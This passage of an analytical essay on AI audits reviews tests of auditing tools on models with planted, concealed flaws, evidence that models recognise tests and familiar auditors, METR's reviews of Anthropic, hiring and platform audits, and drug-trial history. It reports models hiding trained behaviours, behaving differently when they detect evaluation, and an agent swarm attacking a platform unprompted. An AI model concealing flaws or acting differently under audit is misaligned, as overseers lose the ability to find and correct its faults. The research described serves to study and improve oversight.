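These games show that an audit can succeed or fail, but not how often audits succeed. AuditBench comes closer to measuring that. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They put each behaviour in four models, using different training methods, and trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each audit it made ten guesses about the flaw, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any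 guess was right.

| What the AI auditor could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus records from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Conversation plus a tool that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation plus a tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

Some tools made the auditor less effective. The honesty tool often led models to report faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated needlessly. The Petri records made some flaws easier to find and others harder. When models had been deferring to users who were wrong, the auditor found the flaw in 41 of 64 audits with the records, compared with 17 without them. When models had been withholding information to protect animals, it found the flaw in only 37 of 64 audits with the records, compared with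 60 without them. An audit firm might do better by running both methods separately and combining the results.

Each figure in the table comes from 896 audits covering only 14 different behaviours, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type most resembles a frontier model with a real flaw.

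The scoring was generous because it didn't penalize wrong guesses. A client would soon stop listening to a real auditor who made ten accusations to find one flaw. On the other hand, the AI auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and today's best models would probably do better.

### How realistic the planted flaws are

Anyone testing auditors on planted flaws needs to check that the flaws show up, because it's unfair to penalize an auditor for missing one that hardly ever appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao et al., 2026) filtered the smaller models that accompany AuditBench by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour, and tried a new audit method on seven of them. The success rates in the table come from larger models, whose flaws Sheshadri and colleagues had also checked.

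Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models with planted flaws from another published set. These models scored about 14% lower than the original model on conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. The researchers then planted the same flaws with a gentler training method. One tool for reading a model's internal workings became better at revealing the flaw where this method preserved more of the model's general ability. A good tool could therefore fail a planted-flaw test because the test model is damaged.

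A tool can look better in its developers' tests than in later ones. Activation oracles are AI models that answer questions about another model's internal state. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a later experiment in which oracles tended to miss a model's peculiar fixation when built from that same model. An auditor may not have a version of the model without the fixation to use instead. Some published safeguards have also performed worse in independent tests than originally reported.

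Kane and colleagues partly avoided the problem of artificial flaws by also testing their method on natural ones. They briefly trained a small part of a model on examples of bad behaviour, on the theory that a model learns a behaviour faster if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. Other researchers had already found that one Qwen model sometimes falsely claims to have run code. An equally thorough search had found no sign that the model lashes out at users or recommends hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights, the false claims about code reached 64% of the level that full training produced, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

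This is good evidence that the method can detect a flaw nobody planted. But an auditor must already suspect the behaviour to write the examples, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with alternative methods in a realistic audit.

### Whether a second team would find the same flaws

If two competent red teams examined the same model, the overlap between their findings would help show how many flaws both had missed. Suppose each team finds 20 flaws, and five are on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about a quarter of all flaws, which puts the total near 80. Together the teams have found 35, so they have missed about 45, and probably more, because both teams will tend to find the same easy ones. This calculation needs only the two lists, yet no published research seems to compare human red teams this way.

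*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about why their lists might differ. It reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions just told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others set out detailed categories of harm. The researchers then had one AI attacker make 22,500 attacks on five models under 45 versions of the instructions.

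The kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for the choice of model. Those factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. So one developer's model may resist more attacks than another's because the testers had different instructions. Human testers may respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker, but comparing two red-team reports means little unless both include the instructions.

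Results also vary when the same test is repeated. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* describes a 2026 experiment in which AI testers made 400 attempts to break into the same computer system, which was deliberately given many known weaknesses. The most reliable tester fully succeeded in 85% of its attempts, so a client who bought a single test from it would have had about a one in seven chance of an incomplete result. Results were much less consistent on the subtler flaws in AuditBench.

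### What AI test sets measure

Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is easy to repeat but may not measure what its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured its intended subject. Most defined that subject, but almost half of the definitions were contested, a particular problem for ideas like harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

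Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a customer may mistake random variation for progress. If one model gives a dangerous answer to six of 100 questions and its successor to three, the developer can announce that it has halved the rate, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

The review covered papers from 2018 to 2024, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. Newer safety tests may be better. A benchmark may also be valid even if its paper gives no evidence of that, but its users have no way to know.

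### Whether tests predict behaviour after release

The most direct check on a pre-release test is to compare its result with what the model does after release. OpenAI did this for two testing methods, using three of its GPT-5 models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The conventional method used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The alternative took a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply.

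When the rate of forbidden content changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the conventional test, which is barely better than chance. Both figures rest on at most 27 predictions, covering nine types of forbidden content across three releases. But the gap is large, and the researchers had fixed their predictions for the newest model before looking at the results.

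Predicting exact rates was harder. For the newest model, replaying conversations was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the last release. The worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search for information, which the model did 21 times as often as predicted. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, which may be fixable.

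None of this shows that tests can predict serious incidents. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Testers can deliberately look for rare failures, but they learn little about how often those failures happen. For this reason, Anthropic advises caution about the frequency estimates from its own audits.

Outside auditors are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't see a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues instead used a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With it, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not by enough to rely on.

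Real conversations may work better partly because models recognise ordinary tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, but an auditor can't assume this. Benchmarks can also miss flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models trained to sound warmer, which made errors such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often but had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable models.

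### Models that recognise the person asking

An auditor's name may also affect the result. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, celebrities and ordinary Americans.

The average effects were small. With prominent AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused their borderline requests no more or less often. But Claude behaved noticeably differently with a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5.0 percentage points and it was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. In a comparison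 of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell than with an ordinary user.

Most of these measures are based on models' statements about themselves, so they don't show that a famous auditor would miss a dangerous flaw. Still, auditors can avoid the problem with little effort by testing under ordinary names and accounts. They can also repeat a sample of tests under different identities to see whether the answers change. They shouldn't rely on a model's reasoning to show whether it has recognised them, because the newest GPT and Claude models' reasoning almost never mentioned this.

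Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample models' behavior without the models detecting it. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random sampling does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, because sampling ordinary use can show how often a known problem occurs, but finding a new one before release requires looking for it.

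### Methods with and without evidence

Some audit methods have found flaws in a fair test, but nobody can yet give a reliable detection rate for any of them on frontier models. Other methods have no published test of this kind.

| Method | Evidence that it finds real flaws | What a further test should measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI agent, with a person reading individual conversations | Some, for models that don't hide | Success with models trained to hide |
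| Searching training data and model internals | Some, for one hidden goal | Success on many kinds of flaw |
| Replaying real conversations | Some, for common misbehaviour | Rare failures and long tasks |
| Human red teaming | Successful attacks prove a flaw is real | The share of flaws that a team misses |
| Conversation alone, to detect deliberate underperformance | Poor in the one adversarial game | Results with more teams and models |
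| Staff interviews | None either way | Whether auditors notice practices that contradict company policy |
| Review of safety policies and records | None either way | Whether auditors notice false entries |

The last two methods could still be among the most valuable. Auditors might learn from a short interview that a company ignores its own release rules, which they could not learn by prompting its model. Researchers could test document review much as they test model audits. With a developer's permission, they could give auditors a copy of its records, altered so that a few failed safety tests appear as passes, and count how many of these the auditors question.

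## What the first AI audits have found and changed

Companies and regulators began using AI audits before researchers had tested the methods. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023, large online platforms have published yearly audits in the European Union since 2024, and in 2026 an outside evaluator spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. There is now a small record of what auditors find and what clients do next, but hardly anyone has gone back to measure the results.

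### New York's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the US, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results. The auditor makes one calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

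impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 150 women (24%), the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though it may face a lawsuit under other laws. The ratio also doesn't show whether the software picks good employees, since a tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group.

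Auditors may combine data from several employers, which can hide disparities at each one. For example, two firms might each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. The software selects 50 men and 25 women at the first firm, and 25 men and 50 women at the second. At each firm, one sex is selected at half the rate of the other, a ratio of 0.5, but the ratio in the combined data is 1.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Employers may have ignored the law, but these counts don't prove it, because the law applies only when software replaces human judgement or largely determines the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If only 18 of the 391 used software that the law covered, all of them may have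 complied, but if 100 did, more than four fifths broke the law. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, and the study is named after this problem.

Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The software may have been that fair, but an employer who gets a bad result can also give its recruiters more say, decide that the law no longer applies, and publish nothing. The published audits would then look good even if many tools had failed, much as published credit ratings look good when companies can hide the bad ones.

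In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how well New York City enforced the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Applicants rarely know why they were rejected, so they have little basis for a complaint. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may turn out to be compliant, but the department still did badly in what was in effect a back-check of its work.

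The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that the scope of New York's audit law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. No published study seems to have measured whether hiring became fairer. The law's narrow definition of an audit is probably also a problem. An auditor who notices that a tool marks down disabled applicants does not have to calculate an impact ratio for them. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance, some of whom felt that standards often limit what an assessment can achieve.

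### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit. These audits are much broader than New York's. Auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the act, including its duty to assess and reduce risks from its service, such as the spread of illegal content. Their opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The first reports, many by large accounting firms, came out in late 2024.

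The act handles unfavourable findings better than New York's law does. The auditor must recommend changes, and the company has a month to say what it will do or explain why it refuses. Both documents become public, so the next year's auditor can check whether the company did what it said it would. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit.

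It is harder to say whether the platforms became safer. An auditor can confirm that a company wrote a risk assessment on time, but the act gives no figure for how much illegal content is too much. In December 2025 the European Commission imposed the most prominent penalty so far, fining X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertisement archive and researchers' access to data. That case did not originate with an audit, since the Commission had opened it in 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. Audits may still have prompted less visible improvements, but without an independent retest the evidence is mostly the platforms' own account of what they changed.

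### Face-analysis companies that fixed their errors

The best evidence that an AI audit changed a product is now quite old. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru published an audit of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe, and found that the errors were heavily concentrated among women with darker skin. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

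| Company | First audit | Second audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions of their software within seven months. Microsoft's new version misclassified about four of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test, down from about 56, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

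We can be less certain that the audit caused all of the improvement. The first audit didn't test Amazon and Kairos, so they may also have been improving, from even higher error rates. The tested companies could also have tuned their software to do well on this kind of photograph. But all three tested companies had improved, while the two untested ones still made errors at the tested companies' old rate, which is roughly what we'd expect if publicity made the difference.

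Buolamwini and Gebru had no contract with the companies and needed only the access that any customer could buy. Unlike an auditor of a frontier model, they tested software that did one simple task with a known right answer, so companies could not easily dispute the result, and anyone could repeat the test. The second audit still measured errors rather than harm. More accurate gender guesses might spare some women an insult or a false match, but they might also make unwelcome surveillance work better.

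### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. It has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low, starting in 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage. Two of METR's 2026 reviews show what a well-informed auditor can find in a company's safety case.

METR (2026) examined a claim in Anthropic's February risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it straight away, their answers would have been compatible with a chance of 1% or 49%.

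In fact, five participants had initially answered something else. Anthropic messaged those five for clarification, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Following up only with people who give worrying answers is a poor method because it leaves any mistakes in the reassuring answers uncorrected. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the published statement was wrong.

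METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating such research. A simple pass or fail would have hidden this useful finding.

The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, dropped the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. That correction would change the client's report but not a model or its safeguards. METR also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%". METR's official review began in March, after the model's release, so it could not have affected the release decision.

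The second review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August the company said publicly that the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was technically consistent with 1.97, but it understated the speedup, and an outsider could not have discovered this without the private version.

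METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The review may have contributed to that decision, but Anthropic gave a different reason, and the timing alone is weak evidence that it did.

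METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held around 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It estimated that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

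That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR was open about this uncertainty, which counts in its favour, but there is no known right answer to check its estimate against. Outsiders also can't fully repeat the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

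### A framework tested on two systems

METR's reviews depended heavily on the judgement of a few specialists. Other researchers are trying to write down a procedure that any trained assessor could follow. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a prototype with four parts:

1. A chart shows who is responsible for each stage of a system's life, from the first idea to monitoring after launch.
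2. A set of interview questions covers leaders, designers, developers, users and the people whom the system affects.
3. A scoring guide rates each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for how the team worked and what it achieved.
4. A report template gives an overall grade and recommends improvements. One of the possible grades is that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

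Kim and colleagues tried it on two systems, interviewing four people about a tool that labelled a large company's business documents and seven about one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They found serious problems. The company had built its tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, despite thin evidence that the idea was feasible. One project team had not properly consulted the intended users and ended up "building something that no one was asking for". An employee at the housing agency wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out.

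These findings give some support for interviewing staff, a method that nobody has tested with planted flaws. But the staff had usually noticed the problems already, and the company had abandoned the labelling tool before the assessment began. An experienced consultant with no framework might have heard the same complaints. Kim and colleagues also used the first system to develop the scoring guide, so assessing that system was hardly an independent test of the guide. They did not collect data on either system's results, even though the guide includes ratings for results.

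Six experts then heard a ten-minute presentation and were mostly positive about the framework. One thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. Opinions like these can reveal obvious gaps, but they can't show that the framework works. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a real test would randomly assign organisations to use the framework or not, help them carry out the recommendations, and follow their systems for years. PwC, which sells assurance, partly funded their work and is large enough to help pay for such a trial.

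Even this modest testing is unusual. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research finding that about two thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

The audits and trials so far look like this at the three levels of efficacy:

| Assessment | Found real flaws | Changed what the client did | Reduced harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York hiring tools | Few in the published reports | Unknown | Not measured |
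| EU platforms | Some breaches of the act | Companies must respond publicly, but few independent retests | Not measured |
| Face analysis | Yes | Yes, as a second test confirmed | Only errors measured |
| METR on the February report | Yes, in the evidence | A correction expected | Not measured |
| METR on the August report | Yes, in the public wording | Possibly | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues' prototype | Yes, by employees' accounts | Not tested | Not measured |

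The clearest success in the table came from auditors nobody had hired, who later checked whether the product had changed. There are too few cases to show that hired auditors do worse. But auditors don't seem to need deep access to get a product changed, and having it doesn't seem to be enough to show that anything changed.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately.

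Such evaluators would help to verify a slowdown in AI development, for which Amodei gave two main reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could do enormous damage within a year. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) also quotes him admitting a weakness in Anthropic's long published reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR's later discovery about the factor of two is a good example of this.

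Maurice Chiodo, who wants auditors to sample models' behaviour unnoticed, agrees that they need access to people. He told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to auditors as none. But he objects to seating auditors alongside the staff, because they will go for drinks together on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

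SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this has already happened to some extent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to decline the audit. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors answer to a government, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

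METR published findings in November that were awkward for Anthropic, which is some evidence against capture. But eleven weeks is little time for auditors to become friendly with staff, and the worry is mainly about what happens after several years. Audits of brands' supplier factories suggest that familiarity may have a real but modest effect, though those auditors only visited and did not share an office with the people they were checking.

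Redaction is the other main point of disagreement. Krywko reports that Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any such right concedes the argument from the start. Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Some secrecy is surely necessary, because a full account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help others do the same. But "proprietary" could cover almost anything in a company's files, and readers can't judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing what was removed.

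The terms of review have improved with practice. During the review of the February report, Anthropic could redact material or veto publication, but did neither. For the November work it could only redact, and METR could disclose whether the redacted material mattered to its conclusions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) sets a stricter condition, that impartial assessors should face no constraint on what they investigate or how they describe their findings. METR seems to come close on describing findings, since it could freely share its highest-level conclusions. Its freedom to investigate is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

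The Center's September article adds that outside assessment can miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. METR's work on catastrophic risk may well avoid the first problem, but it wasn't designed to help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool, so different auditors will have to cover different harms.

Evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who own shares in the company. METR took no payment for its November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would have a lot to lose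 from a bad relationship with a leading developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, similar to the central fund that paid Gujarat's auditors.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks the more basic question of whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei has partly conceded the point. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was proposing embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. A law could stop a company from sending its evaluators away and could put someone else in charge of choosing and paying them.

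METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. To check METR's reading, a second team, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR, could study the same private material and write its own conclusions without seeing METR's. If the two teams disagreed widely about the acceleration or the threshold, the public would learn how much the findings depended on the choice of evaluator, without Anthropic having to make any of its secrets public.

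## How medicine came to require proof that treatments work

Buyers of AI audits have little way of knowing whether the audits reduce harm. Doctors and patients had much the same problem with medicines until 1962, because American drug makers could sell a new drug without showing that it worked. Congress then began requiring proof before sale, and researchers have since learned to count deaths instead of relying on reassuring test results, and to declare in advance what they will measure. Surgery has never had an approval rule like the one for drugs, so it gives some idea of what happens when there is evidence but nobody has to act on it.

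### Proof before sale

A 1938 US law required drug makers to show that new drugs were safe. A company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the agency didn't object. Companies also routinely sent doctors new drugs to try on patients.

Then doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries, caused severe birth defects. Investigators linked it to 17 cases in the United States. Senator Estes Kefauver reintroduced a drug bill with provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent another such disaster, and Congress passed it unanimously in October 1962. Before selling a drug, manufacturers now had to prove that it was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies by qualified experts. Many people recover without treatment, so a controlled study compares patients who get the drug with similar patients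 who don't. By 1970 the FDA expected companies to submit the results of randomised trials.

The thalidomide scandal was about safety, but it gave Congress the votes for a much broader rule that also required proof of efficacy. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which may have worked well as a sedative. The AI incidents of 2026 have led to demands for outside auditors, but not yet to a rule that auditors must prove their methods work.

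The 1962 law also required manufacturers to show that a new drug worked before they could sell it. Previously, a drug that nobody had properly tested could stay on sale until someone showed that it was useless. Active fund managers never faced such a rule, so they could keep charging fees while economists had to collect the evidence against them.

### The drugs already on sale

Congress told the FDA to apply the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to assess more than 3,400 drugs. The FDA then reviewed their reports and published its own findings. It withdrew approval from drugs that lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, and manufacturers had to stop selling similar products too.

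*A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reproduces figures that the FDA gave to a congressional committee. The drugs under review had more than 16,000 approved uses between them. By 1984, reviewers had found about 2,225 of the drugs effective for at least one use. The other 1,175 or so, about a third, had no proven use, though a few of those cases were still open. The FDA estimated that every approved drug had five similar products on the market, so the review may have removed several thousand products in all.

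It has also taken about 60 years so far. The FDA began collecting evidence from manufacturers in 1966. It issued its latest final decision, on tablets that combine two types of hormone, on 27 May 2026, and five cases are still open.

One reason is that a manufacturer can ask for a hearing and keep selling the drug until the case ends. In February 2016 the open cases covered just under 250 listed products, about 200 of which had no FDA approval. A company with an old drug gains from every year of delay, whereas a company with a new drug wants a quick decision because it can't earn anything from the drug until then. Regulators will probably find it easier to demand evidence for an AI audit method before a whole industry sells it.

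### Heart drugs that improved the wrong measurement

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart. These patients are more likely to die, and Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, note that doctors often gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats. It seemed reasonable that this would keep patients alive, though nobody had shown that it did. Doctors could see on a heart monitor that the drugs suppressed the beats, but this was only a proxy, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about.

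The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in June 1987. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 medical centres planned to enrol 4,400 patients. Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only the patients who responded entered the randomised stage, in which they received either a drug or a placebo and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

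In April 1989 the organisers stopped using two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. These were the final results after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

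The drugs had more than doubled the death rate, causing about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Yet the drugs had succeeded in these patients by the usual measure. The organisers continued to test the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial too because of excess deaths.

An ordinary doctor would have struggled to notice any of this. Among 20 such patients, the doctor would have expected one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs, instead of about one without the drugs. The patients were already at high risk, so a death would not have seemed unusual, and the monitor would have shown every patient improving.

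The investigators couldn't explain why the drugs killed people. The extra beats may have been partly a sign of heart damage that the drugs didn't repair. That would explain only why the drugs didn't help, so they must also have done some harm. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) advises against using either drug in heart attack patients whose irregular beats cause few or no symptoms.

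The 1962 law did not prevent this because it required proof that a drug had the effect claimed on its label, and these drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats. AI audits also mostly rely on proxies, such as how often a model gives a forbidden answer in a test. Lowering that rate may well make the model safer, but benchmarks largely missed unsafe medical advice from models trained to sound warmer.

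### Declaring the outcome in advance

Even a well-run trial can mislead if researchers choose what to report after seeing the results. Suppose that a useless drug has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup> ≈ 40%

Trial registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a trial's primary outcome, the measure by which readers should judge the treatment, after seeing the results. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database where researchers describe a trial's design and name its primary outcome. Many leading medical journals later refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance.

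*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared the results of 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease and related conditions. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

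The success rate may have fallen because researchers could no longer choose their headline result after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to make that measure their headline result, they could have claimed success in about half of the trials, not far below the rate before 2000.

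Kaplan and Irvin examined other explanations. A placebo was the comparison in 64% of the later trials and 60% of the earlier ones, so the later treatments were not held to a tougher standard. Drug companies helped with 23 of the 25 later trials, and their involvement should have made positive results more common, if it had any effect. Selective publication is also an unlikely explanation, because trials this expensive are nearly always published. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials.

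The earlier trials also relied more on proxies, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. Sorting Kaplan and Irvin's list by type of outcome gives these success rates, with a few borderline cases:

| Primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| Illness or death | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |

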